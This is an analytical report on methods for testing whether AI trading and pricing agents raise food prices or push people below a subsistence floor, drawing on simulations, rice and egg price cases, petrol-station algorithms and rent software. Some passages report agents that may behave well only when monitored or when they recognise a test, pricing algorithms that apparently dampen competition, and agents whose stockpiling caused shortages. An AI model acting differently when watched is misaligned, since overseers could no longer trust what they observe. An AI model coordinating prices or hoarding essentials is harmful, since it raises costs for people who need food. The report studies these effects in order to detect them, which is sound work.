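The simulation must account for every tonne of grain harvested as eaten, stored, exported or spoiled. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) accounted for money in the same way in a simulated Nepalese town of 100 language-model agents. The total amount of money matched the sum of the agents' balances at each of 41,328 recorded moments. A similar check on grain would catch programming errors that created or destroyed food.

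The AI agents then replace the traders who handle a stated share of purchases, such as 10%, 30% and 60% in separate experiments. The share of grain the agents buy matters more than the number of agents, since one agent buying for a large miller can move the price further than a hundred buying for village shops. Each agent should have the same model, instructions, tools and forecasts as the deployed system. The remaining traders follow rules based on how human traders behave, including how they react when the agents push up the price.

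Each pair of runs has the same weather, harvests, starting stocks and households. In one run the AI agents trade, and in the other their share of the trading goes to human traders or to a feasible better-behaved agent, depending on the baseline. The result is the difference between the two runs in the number of people below the floor, reported with the total shortfall and the length of the longest hungry spells.

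Joo and colleagues extended pairing in their typhoon experiment. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs may diverge by chance before the typhoon warning arrives. The researchers therefore reused an agent's earlier answer whenever it received exactly the same prompt, which kept the runs identical until the warnings differed. This works well for testing a change in the agents' information, but it helps less when comparing agents with human traders, because those runs diverge on the first day.

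### How many pairs of runs a test needs

Suppose the tester of the grain district wants to detect an average increase of 2,000 people below the floor. The difference between paired runs varies from season to season, with a standard deviation of 10,000 people. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the number of pairs is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10,000 / 2,000)² = 196.

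The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many pairs.

Pairing the two kinds of run by season saves a lot of computing. If good and bad harvests make the headcount vary with a standard deviation of 20,000, a tester who used different seasons for the two kinds would need 1,568 runs of each.

The average can also hide rare disasters. An average of 2,000 could mean that the agents do no harm in 19 seasons out of 20 and push all 40,000 labourers below the floor in the other. The standard deviation would then be about 8,700, close to the figure assumed above. A tester who ran only ten pairs would have a 60% chance of seeing no harm. The test report should therefore state how often the agents caused harm and how bad the worst seasons were.

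The typhoon experiment shows that ten runs can be too few to tell whether an ordering rule reduces costs. Joo and colleagues found that a simple rule that prepared for half of the importer's expected loss cut costs by 6.3 units over 1,000 patterns of customer demand, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 8.1. Over the ten patterns also used to test the language models, the interval ran from a cost increase of 6.9 units to a saving of 26.6.

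### When buying early helps

Buying early moves food from a time of plenty to a time of shortage, so a simulation that treated all storage as hoarding would give the wrong answer. Suppose the grain district has 60 tonnes a day in the first half of a season and traders expect less in the second half. Supply in the second half turns out to be either poor, at 48 tonnes a day, or normal, at 60. The 60,000 better-off people always eat 600 g a day, and the labourers get whatever is left. The table shows a labourer's daily grain for three amounts of storage.

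| Stored per day in the first half | First half | Second half, poor supply | Second half, normal supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 g | 300 g | 600 g |
| 6 tonnes | 450 g | 450 g | 750 g |
| 9 tonnes | 375 g | 525 g | 825 g |

If the supply is poor and nobody stores grain, all the labourers spend the second half below the 400 g floor. Storing six tonnes a day keeps them above it throughout. Storing nine leaves them hungry in the first half instead, even if the shortage never comes. If supply fell below 44 tonnes in the second half, no amount of storage would keep the labourers at the floor all season.

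Competition can lead traders to store the helpful amount. With no storage and a poor supply, grain costs 50 rupees a kilogram in the first half and 100 in the second, so a trader can profit by buying early. Early buying raises the first price and lowers the second until today's price plus the cost of storage equals the price traders expect later. If storage is free, this happens when traders store six tonnes, and grain then costs about 67 rupees in both halves. If they store nine tonnes, they buy at 80 and sell at 57. A tester can therefore look for agents that repeatedly sell stored grain for less than they paid, a sign that they are storing too much.

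Traders may still store too much if they take a rising price as a sign of further rises. Hong, de Paula and Singh (2015), in *Hoard Behavior and Commodity Bubbles*, model a household that can buy rice today at price *p*₀ or wait and pay an unknown price later. The household thinks every later price between a lower bound and an upper bound is equally likely, and the upper bound is

*μ* + *α* *p*₀.

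When *α* is zero, today's price has no effect on expectations, and a household with a small enough budget stores less rice when it becomes more expensive. When *α* is large and the initial price is low, a price rise makes the household expect much higher prices and store more. If many households do this, their purchases could raise the price again. The model takes prices as given, so it does not show how far this process would raise them.

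Hong and colleagues point out that in standard models of storage, high prices usually go with low stocks. They say a necessary condition of a bubble is that stocks build up while prices rise. This condition is not sufficient, because the six tonnes that protect the labourers also raise stocks and prices together.

### The rice crisis of 2007–08

The world rice market offers a recent example of prices driven by fear. India banned rice exports in late 2007, other exporters followed, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy. Dawe and Slayton report that the price of Thai rice rose from $335 a tonne in October 2007 to over $1,000 in April 2008. According to Hong and colleagues, there was no apparent production shock.

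Governments contributed most to this. *Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton, 2009) describes the crisis as an unintended result of decisions in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) agrees, finding that switching to rice from other expensive crops could not explain so large a price rise. A study by Headey, cited in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026), also found that trade shocks were key drivers of the wider food price spike.

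The way the crisis ended suggests that expectations were holding up the price. Japan had about 1.5 million tons of imported rice in storage, which it could not re-export without permission from the United States. In mid-May 2008 the two countries agreed to release it. Japan never shipped the rice, but KUNC's *How Fear Drove World Rice Markets Insane* (2011) reports that the announcement alone started the price falling.

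Hong and colleagues studied hoarding by ordinary families during this crisis, using supermarket records from a panel of more than 100,000 American households. Households that had previously bought rice purchased an average of 19.7 ounces in April 2008, compared with 13.0 in a normal April, and 16.5 ounces in May, compared with 12.6 in a normal May. With the fullest set of controls, the increase was nearly 70% in both months. Asian households, for whom rice is more often a staple, began stocking up in March, and in April and May they bought 100% to 150% more than normal.

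Households bought less rice than usual in July and August, which suggests they were eating rice they had stored. Hoarding was heaviest in counties where the price had risen most. It also spread to people who hardly ate rice, since many households that had never bought it made their first and only purchase in April or May.

The most useful result for a simulation is that in normal months households bought less rice when it cost more, but in April and May 2008 they bought more. A demand curve fitted to ordinary years would have predicted a fall in purchases just as the run on the shops began.

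The study doesn't establish how much these households raised the price. The families were mostly well off and had plenty of other food. They had no plans to resell the rice, and each bought only a few extra ounces. Timmer, an economist who worked on the plan to release Japan's stock, notes that rice keeps for well over a year and that hundreds of millions of farmers and billions of consumers handle it. If a billion people each kept one extra kilogram, they would hold a million tonnes, which is close to the size of the stock that calmed the market. Shopping agents that reorder food for many households could create a similar surge in buying if they all reacted to the same news, but nobody has observed this.

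### Order swings in supply chains

Companies in a supply chain also react to one another's orders. Researchers often study this with the beer distribution game, a management exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next company up the chain. Players cannot see the others' stock, and goods take weeks to arrive. When players run short, they order more, lose track of what is already on the way, and order again. A small change in customer demand can grow into large swings at the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

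In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared them with more than 100 students. Agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams', and agents running on the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. The best set-up reduced costs by as much as 80%. In a food supply chain, these savings might lower prices for customers.

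The agents were less consistent than these averages suggest. Over 30 runs of the 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs with identical customer demand, but the differences were larger further up the supply chain and in later weeks. Having each agent take a majority vote over 10 or 100 of its own answers did not fix the inconsistency, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering rule. A fixed budget helped more, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, because an agent that ran out of stock could no longer respond with a huge order.

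This randomness also affects how many seasons the tester needs. Suppose half the variance between pairs in the grain district comes from the agents' own inconsistency. Running the agents four times in each season would reduce the number of seasons needed from 196 to 123, but increase the number of runs with agents from 196 to 492. Adding seasons is therefore a better use of computing than repeating runs, unless the tester has few realistic seasons to draw on.

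Experiments differ on how much agents amplify swings in demand. In the supply chain game run by Amar, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. In the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues, none of the four models tested amplified demand in normal weather. Both the models and the games differed between the two experiments. Amar's textbook ordering rule amplified demand about 41 times at the supplier, while the textbook rule in the typhoon experiment barely amplified it. Including a simple rule in every test helps separate the effect of the agents from that of the game.

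Large swings don't always reach customers. The companies in Amar's game still met at least 94% of customer demand in every run with language models. A tester who scored only the size of the swings could report serious harm even when customers got nearly everything they wanted.

In the typhoon experiment, stockpiling caused a shortage within the chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5's agents gave goods already on the way at most 27% of the weight they gave to stock in hand, compared with 34% for people in an earlier beer game. Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering before and during the port closure, which drained the importer's warehouse. When the warnings proved right, the importer's unfilled orders were three times as large as they would have been without a warning. Most of the extra cost came from this shortage, which measuring only the size of the stockpile would have missed.

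### When many agents act as one large trader

Agents that make the same mistakes can move a market like a single large trader. If *ρ* is again the correlation between any two agents' errors, *N* agents are worth this many independent ones:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same language model answered forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at about 0.68. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than one agent working alone.

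In the grain district, suppose ten agents each store 0.6 tonnes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes because their forecasts vary. Together they store six tonnes on average, which is the helpful amount. The labourers fall below the floor if the total exceeds eight tonnes. If the agents' forecast errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of this is about 2%. If the errors are as correlated as the answers in the forecasting experiment, it is about 21%.

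Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that comes from being accurate. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that shared errors could turn the agents' apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from several companies and adding conventional optimisation software that does not depend on a language model. Adding the software looks more promising, because the companies' models make such similar errors.

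These correlations probably overstate how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Similarly, a flood that nobody could have predicted will surprise every forecaster. A tester should therefore measure how strongly agents' orders move together when the agents receive different private information, and compare this with the same measurement for human traders, who also read the same news. The test should include markets with one model, several models, and a mixture of models and simple rules.

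### How the simulation can go wrong

Simulated households may respond unrealistically to money and prices. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents in their simulated town. The recipients spent only 3% to 4% of it, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. When the number of arriving tourists rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but the owners changed only 0.3% of menu prices and wages stayed almost the same. In a town like this, trading agents could buy up much of the grain without raising its price, and the tester would wrongly conclude that they did no harm. To find such errors, the tester can change prices or incomes by a known amount before adding any trading agents, and compare the households' response with surveys.

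Simulated households that cannot adapt cause the opposite error. Real families switch to cheaper grains, borrow, or cut other spending. Rischke compares a method that models how households in each income group change what they eat with a simpler one that estimates calories from income without modeling those changes directly. The simpler method is faster, but a model that leaves out too much adaptation will predict mass hunger in past seasons when people coped. A tester who allows for adaptation should also record what people sold or gave up to keep eating.

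The agents may also recognise the test. Language models have probably read about the beer game, so Joo and colleagues never mentioned it in their prompts. Amar's agents knew that someone was recording rule violations, so their good behaviour may not carry over to an unmonitored market. A tester can change the names of the goods, companies and places but keep the numbers the same. If the agents' orders change, they are responding to something other than the market. If the orders don't change, the agents may still have recognised both versions, so the tester should also compare the orders with records from real use.

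A simulation that leaves out government action can match quiet years well and still miss a crisis. Without export bans, it would underestimate the rise in rice prices in early 2008, and without the agreement on Japan's stock, it would miss the sudden fall that followed. When Cui and colleagues removed the regulator's announcements, simulated shortages lasted 19.1% longer than real ones, compared with 4.5% longer when the announcements were included. Governments also respond to what agents do. If the agents' buying raises the price and a neighbouring country then bans exports, the ban may do more harm than the buying.

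Changing one assumption can reverse a simulation's result. Under the typhoon experiment's basic assumptions, a simple rule that had the importer prepare for its full expected loss raised costs slightly. When the researchers changed one assumption at a time, the rule lowered costs in three of the eight new settings, including one where the port recovered more slowly, and raised them in the other five. In the town simulation, replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. Karten and colleagues found that firms went bankrupt with some models and survived with another. A conclusion about AI agents in general therefore needs tests with several models.

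The length of the run can have the same effect. After two weeks, the ranking of the simulated town's agents by wealth had barely changed from the start, with a correlation of 0.96, so someone who stopped then would have concluded that poor households stay poor. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75.

### Back-testing and sensitivity analysis

A back-test runs the simulation on a past event and compares the results with what happened. For the 2008 rice crisis, the tester would start with what people knew in autumn 2007 and introduce each export ban on its actual date. Simulated households that eat a lot of rice should begin to hoard in March, and those that eat less should begin in April. Both groups should also buy more as the price rises, and less than usual in July and August. Matching all these patterns is harder than matching the peak price, which a tester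 could do by adjusting one or two numbers.

This back-test would check the simulated households and market, but not the AI agents, because AI agents were not buying rice in 2008. Language models may also reproduce how the crisis ended from their training data. Simulating the households with simple rules instead of language models avoids this problem, and changing names and dates may reduce it.

The accuracy of the drug shortage simulation varied with the model and the type of case. Cui and colleagues compared the lengths of simulated and real shortages. In 11 cases where a manufacturer had stopped production, the simulated shortages were on average 4.5% too long with GPT-4o, 19% too long with DeepSeek V3.2 and 36% too short with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 40 cases with no stated cause, they were 35% too short with GPT-4o, compared with 23% too short when the model predicted the whole shortage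 in a single request. These averages can understate the errors, because shortages that are too short offset those that are too long.

A failed back-test is a good reason to reject or repair a simulation, but a successful one is weaker evidence that the simulation is right. Two simulations could both reproduce the 2008 price of rice, one because its traders hoard and the other because its governments ban exports, and then make different predictions about what AI purchasing agents would do. Back-tests on several different crises make it less likely that a simulation passes for the wrong reasons.

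Sensitivity analysis varies the uncertain assumptions, separately and in combination, within the range that the evidence allows. If the agents push thousands of people below the floor under every plausible combination, the result does not depend on any one guess. If the harm disappears under some combinations, the tester knows which assumptions to investigate. Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal the effect of something the simulation leaves out, such as help from neighbours. Nor can running more pairs, which reduces only the error due to chance.

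In the grain district, the result can depend entirely on how much extra money labourers are assumed to find when prices rise. If each labourer could find two more rupees a day when grain costs 80 rupees a kilogram, they would all just reach the floor, and the number below it would fall from 40,000 to zero. Surveying labourers about how they paid for food the last time prices rose would improve this test more than running the simulation another thousand times.

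## Measuring the effect of algorithms on prices in real markets

If a simulation predicts that purchasing agents will raise the price of grain by 6%, only real prices can confirm it. No published study seems to have measured how AI agents change the price of an essential good. The nearest evidence comes from software that sets or recommends prices for German petrol stations and American landlords. This software became common before agents built on language models did.

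### Comparing the change with and without algorithms

Suppose grain shops in ten towns start using pricing software. Over the next year their average price rises from 50 to 56 rupees a kilogram. In ten other towns, where no shop uses the software, it rises from 48 to 51. A poor harvest or dearer fuel would affect all twenty towns, so the tester subtracts the second change from the first:

(56 − 50) − (51 − 48) = 3 rupees.

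Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing prices before and after in the first ten towns would have given an estimated effect of 6 rupees, and comparing final prices would have given 5.

The estimate of 3 rupees is right only if prices in both groups would have risen equally without the software. The tester can't observe this, but can check whether prices in the two groups moved together in earlier years. The estimate would also be wrong if shops adopted the software because they expected prices to change, or if something else that affects prices, such as a new tax, arrived in the same towns at the same time. It would be wrong, too, if the software affected prices in the comparison towns, which is hard to avoid when towns trade food with each other.

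### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of this kind for pricing algorithms. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, so the researchers had detailed prices for every station from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The software learns from past sales and rivals' prices, and its developers say most customers let it run without human intervention.

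The data did not show which stations used algorithmic pricing, and firms rarely disclose their pricing technology (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*). The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, list four signs in their 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how many times a day the station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. They classed the station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other.

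Some stations will meet this test by chance, because every station has a week of greatest change even if it never buys software. A station could also meet it because a new manager changed several habits at once. However, most of the changes came in mid-2017, just as the software became available, and chance would not produce that clustering. Misclassifying stations would usually make the measured effect too small, because it puts some users in the comparison group and some non-users among the adopters.

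The researchers also had to allow for better-managed stations, or stations in growing towns, being more likely to adopt the software. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters was promoting it. In an invented example, promotion makes a station 50 percentage points more likely to adopt, and margins at stations of promoting brands rise by 0.4 cents a litre more than at other stations. If promotion affects margins only through adoption, adoption raises margins by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 cents a litre. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as a loyalty scheme. As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality instead, since the software needs a good connection. The results were similar but somewhat larger.

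Assad and colleagues reported in a January 2021 draft that adoption raised the average station's margin by 0.8 cents a litre. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in their average margin, and their highest prices fell. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but if both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents and prices by 4 cents. Petrol cost roughly 1.35 euros a litre at the time, so a 38% rise in the margin meant a rise of about 3% in the pump price.

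The figures changed between versions of the study.

| | January 2021 draft | Version accepted for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Signs used to infer adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Rise in margin from adoption, all stations | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise in margin where every station in the market adopted | about 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

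In a still earlier draft, from 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated a rise of 9%, which they found only at stations with competitors, and a rise of 28% where both stations in a pair had adopted. The direction of the effect and its dependence on competition stayed the same in each revision, but its size depended on how the researchers identified adopters. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, rated an early draft as "weak positive" evidence.

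The comparison by number of competitors fits a reduction in competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. The timing also fits, because margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. By then, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. A station that expects rivals to match its cuts immediately has little reason to cut. Shell's price-matching policy could produce similar behaviour, but it began in 2015, two years earlier, so it does not easily explain a change that followed adoption.

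The study can't show whether rivals used the same software. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a widely used supplier in Germany. If competing stations relied on it, the supplier might have linked their prices in a way that separate programs would not. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. Researchers studying AI agents would face the same gap, because they would need to know which firms use the same underlying model.

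### When trade spreads the effect

Petrol stations compete mostly with others nearby, so postcodes are a reasonable, though imperfect, way to separate one market from another. Grain markets are harder to separate. When agents buy up grain in one town, its price rises, and merchants send grain there from neighbouring towns. Those towns then have less grain, so their prices rise too, even though nobody there uses an agent.

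Suppose agents cause a 6% rise where they trade and a 4% rise elsewhere. A difference-in-differences comparison shows 6 − 4 = 2%. If 40% of people live in the towns with agents, the true average rise is

0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 4% = 4.8%.

An analyst who trusted the comparison would estimate a 2% price rise for the 40% and none for everyone else. The average would be 0.8%, one-sixth of the true effect. If trade were so easy that prices rose equally everywhere, the analyst would find no effect.

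The comparison can also overstate the effect. If agents ship grain out of the towns where they trade, prices might rise by 6% there and fall by 2% elsewhere. The comparison would then show a rise of 8%, although the average price had risen by only 1.2%. More data from the same towns would not correct either error.

One remedy is to compare places that trade little with each other. A closed border, a mountain range or a ban on exports can separate markets, as the bans between Indian provinces did in 1942. A tester can check the separation by looking at past local shocks. If a flood in one region did not move prices in the other, agents' purchases in the first probably won't either. But places that are far apart may also differ in their harvests and wages, so their prices are less likely to follow the same trend.

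Varying the share of agents gives more information. A regulator could allow agents in none of the towns in some regions, a quarter in others, half in others, and so on, choosing the regions and towns at random. The tester then fits

price change = *α* + *βD* + *γS*,

where *D* is 1 for a town with agents and 0 for a town without, and *S* is the share of towns in the region that have them. The constant *α* captures changes common to every region. If *β* is 2% and *γ* is 8%, then in a region where half the towns have agents, prices rise by 4% in the towns without them and by 6% in the towns with them. This recovers both effects, provided the regions trade little with one another.

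The formula also predicts a 10% rise if every town has agents, assuming the effect grows steadily with the agents' share of trade. The petrol results suggest this assumption may not hold. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted the algorithms, so a trial that stopped at partial adoption would have predicted no harm from full adoption. The trial should include regions where agents handle nearly all the trade, or at least its results should not be used to predict effects beyond the shares it tested.

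A regulator could instead switch the agents off across a whole region in randomly chosen weeks. This works better for agents that set prices than for agents that store grain, because grain bought in one week still affects supply in the next.

Where no suitable comparison exists, economists can build a structural model, a set of equations for how buyers, sellers and traders behave, and use it to calculate prices without the agents. In the simplest version, supply is fixed in the short run and the percentage price rise is roughly

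share of supply removed / elasticity of demand,

where the elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If agents put 3% of the grain into storage and the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by about 6%. If the elasticity is 0.3, it rises by about 10%. The model covers the whole market and so avoids the spillover problem, but its answer is only as good as the estimate of the elasticity. Demand in a panic may also behave differently, as American rice shoppers showed in 2008 by buying more when the price was high.

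### Rent-setting software

The rental market shows why such a model is needed. Tenants who can't afford a building with pricing software look elsewhere, which can push up rents in buildings without it. Comparing rents in the two groups of buildings would then understate the software's effect.

The best-known supplier is the American company RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. By 2023, more than 20 lawsuits had accused it of helping landlords coordinate on higher rents, according to Clark and Ershov. The central question is whether the software raised rents by coordinating landlords or only helped each landlord respond to the market.

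The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used data from 2005 to 2019 to compare American apartment buildings whose managers had adopted such software with buildings whose managers had not. Adopters raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in slumps, which a landlord with better information might do without any coordination. They then used a structural model to test whether each landlord sought the highest profit for its own buildings or landlords with the same software priced as if they were partly sharing profits. The second explanation fitted the data better and implied an extra charge of about $25 a month per apartment.

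In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers applied a similar method to newer data and estimated the effect at about $70 a month in buildings that used the software. The gap between $25 and $70 gives some idea of how uncertain the size of the effect is. Both figures also depend on a model to estimate what landlords would have charged without coordinating, which nobody observed.

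The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents and would limit its training to data at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen property companies agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million in total. None of these agreements required a court to decide whether the software had raised rents, so they do not show how large any effect was.

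### Bird flu and the price of eggs

A recent dispute over eggs shows how hard it can be to tell a shortage from misconduct, even with detailed records. The average American supermarket price of a dozen eggs rose from $1.93 in January 2022 to $4.82 a year later, according to SEJ's *Maybe There Was an Egg Cartel After All* (2026). It reached a record of about $6.23 in March 2025.

Bird flu was an obvious explanation for high egg prices. It contributed to the deaths of 43 million laying hens in 2022 and returned in the winter of 2024–25. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, calculated that the second wave removed more than 11% of American laying hens in three months and argued that this could roughly double the price. People buy almost as many eggs when they cost more, and farmers can't quickly produce extra. New hens take about six months to start laying, according to *Economists Tackle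 Estimating Consumer Effects Following the Loss of Billions of Birds*, from the University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture. Fortune reported in February 2025 that economists did not see the record prices as a sure sign of anything improper.

In June 2026 the federal government and 17 states accused three large egg producers, Cal-Maine, Versova and Hickman's, of having conspired since 2022 to raise prices. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2026) describes a scheme that depended on the daily egg prices published by the company Urner Barry, which many supermarket contracts follow. Urner Barry bases these prices partly on bids at an online exchange, where producers sometimes buy extra eggs for their customers. A producer that sells a hundred loads at the published price and buys five can gain from bidding the price up, even if it overpays for the five.

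The complaint quotes executives' messages. In October 2022, a Cal-Maine executive texted the head of Hickman's, "We are bidding up. Let's hold it today." One morning that December, the head of Hickman's urged the others to hurry because Hickman's had placed 15 of the 16 bids on the exchange. The three companies then placed dozens of bids, while all other bidders combined placed fewer than six. Urner Barry raised its prices that day.

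Heavy bidding alone would not distinguish a conspiracy from a shortage, since companies short of eggs also bid high. Two days later, after a seller responded to bids Versova had placed above the published price for the north-western states, one executive told another to delete the bids. This is stronger evidence of a conspiracy, because a company that needed the eggs would have bought them.

This is good evidence of what the companies intended, but it does not show how much of the price rise they caused. Urner Barry's prices rose every day from 19 to 22 December, but bird flu was also reducing supply, and executives may have bid hardest when they already expected an increase. The complaint does not estimate the overcharge, but it notes that prices fell sharply from their February 2025 peak after the companies learned of the investigation on 5 March. However, farmers were also rebuilding their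 flocks, and an economist quoted in OPB's *Egg prices have taken a beating. What's behind the drop?* (2026) says this helped bring prices down. Cal-Maine says its communications had no effect on egg prices, according to Food Dive.

To measure the companies' share, an investigator could use data from earlier outbreaks to predict the price from the number of hens, and then check whether actual prices were higher than predicted during the weeks of coordinated bidding. Even this would need care, because researchers at the University of Arkansas found it difficult to separate the effect of bird flu in 2022 from those of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

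The companies agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing, and to pay $3.3 million and donate 53 million eggs (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Egg producers will pay $3.3M and donate 53 million eggs*). The settlements need a court's approval, and on 4 August 2026 the Justice Department's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Cal-Maine Foods, Inc., et al* (2026), still listed the judgments as proposed.

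The complaint does not allege that any algorithm took part. People arranged the bids by phone, text and email to influence human market reporters. If AI purchasing agents learned to bid in the same way, there might be no messages, and investigators would have to rely on the bids themselves. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Cal-Maine would create a useful record of bids. Twice a year for five years, the company would have to explain under oath why it deleted each bid, unless it had bought the eggs elsewhere. A regulator could require the same of firms whose AI agents bid for food.

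### Screening for collusion

A collusion screen is a statistical test for patterns that colluding firms tend to leave in prices or bids. These patterns include prices that stay the same while costs change, market shares that never change, and rivals that immediately match price cuts but ignore increases. In the egg market, a screen could have checked for bids that came just before Urner Barry published its prices, exceeded those prices, and disappeared when a seller responded.

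Even an accurate screen raises many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 local markets have colluding sellers, and a screen detects 80% of these but also flags 5% of the honest markets. It will flag 16 colluding markets and 49 honest ones, so about three in four alarms will be false. Requiring a second, equally accurate sign of collusion would leave about 13 colluding markets and 2 or 3 honest ones, if the two signs are independent. They may not be, because a sudden shortage could make honest sellers both raise prices together and bid heavily.

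Slowness to pass on falls in the price of oil may not be a reliable sign that petrol stations are colluding, although a popular theory holds that it is. In *Collusion and Price Transmission*, a student essay on German petrol, Hagman (2024) identified pairs of brands that seemed to collude and compared them with the rest. The two groups responded to rises and falls in the oil price in the same way. Hagman had to infer which brands were colluding, so mistakes at that step could have hidden a difference. Even so, a regulator should test any sign of collusion on known cases before relying on it.

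Screens designed for human cartels could also miss AI sellers. In Lee's laboratory tests, some agents kept prices high because they had mostly stopped reacting to rivals, so a screen for punishment of price cuts would have missed them. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities also test pricing algorithms directly by simulating a rival's price cut and recording the response. Authorities would then not have to wait for suspicious prices to appear in a real market, though an algorithm that learns may behave differently later.

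If agents all hoard grain because they rely on the same forecast, no collusion screen will detect it, since each agent is acting on its own. Screens can therefore help choose which markets to investigate more closely, but a clean result is little evidence that people can afford food.

### AI-assisted pricing in American grocery shops

Digital price tags are rapidly replacing paper ones in American supermarkets, and AI tools help retailers decide what to charge by predicting how customers will respond. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports growing suspicion that shops charge different people different prices. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, denies using the tags to change prices according to the shopper, the weather or the time of day. Some claims on social media are false, including one that Walmart's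 tags scan shoppers' faces. Legislators in at least 30 states considered bills on pricing in 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy on companies that fail to disclose their use of personal data to set individual prices.

These reports show that the technology is spreading, but not that it has made food more expensive. *Hungry & Broke in America*, a paper from the Leadership Center for Attorney General Studies, reports that grocery prices rose by more than 32% between January 2020 and September 2026, and lists supply disruptions, energy costs, drought and disease among the causes. Anyone who simply compared prices before and after the software was adopted would attribute the increases from all these causes to the software.

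When a chain installs digital price tags in some shops before others, a tester could compare the change in prices between the two groups. The tester would need to know both when each shop installed the tags and when it began using pricing software, since a shop can have digital tags and still set its prices as before. Managers may also not follow the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people who could choose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm repeatedly overrode or undercut it. The researchers found only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion.

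Walmart plans to put digital price tags in all its American shops, which will leave none without them for comparison. Testers therefore need to start recording prices before the tags arrive. To detect whether a shop charges individual shoppers different prices, they also need several shoppers with different purchase histories to check the same goods there at the same time, because the shop's average price would hide the differences.

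### From a price effect to lost access

To estimate the harm from a price effect, the tester first works out what households pay. If wholesale cost makes up 60% of a shop's price, a 10% rise in the wholesale price raises the shop's price by 6% when the shop passes on the whole increase. The tester then needs to know how much each household can spend.

Suppose the 40,000 labourers in the grain district have different daily budgets for grain, rather than 30 rupees each. Five groups of 8,000 have 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 rupees per person. Without the agents, grain would cost 68 rupees a kilogram, so the subsistence floor of 400 g would cost 27.2 rupees, which is more than the poorest group has.

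| Price effect of the agents | Price per kg (rupees) | Cost of 400 g (rupees) | Labourers below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 27.2 | 8,000 |
| 2% | 69.4 | 27.7 | 8,000 |
| 6% | 72.1 | 28.8 | 16,000 |
| 11% | 75.5 | 30.2 | 24,000 |

If the true effect is 6% but trade has reduced the measured effect to 2%, the tester will report that the agents pushed nobody below the floor, when they actually pushed 8,000 people below it. Statistical uncertainty about the effect also makes the number of people uncertain. If the estimate is 6% with a range from 2% to 11%, the tester should report that the agents pushed between 0 and 16,000 people below the floor.

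The tester also has to account for the starting price and any change in wages. If grain had cost 50 rupees, a 6% rise would have left all five groups above the floor.

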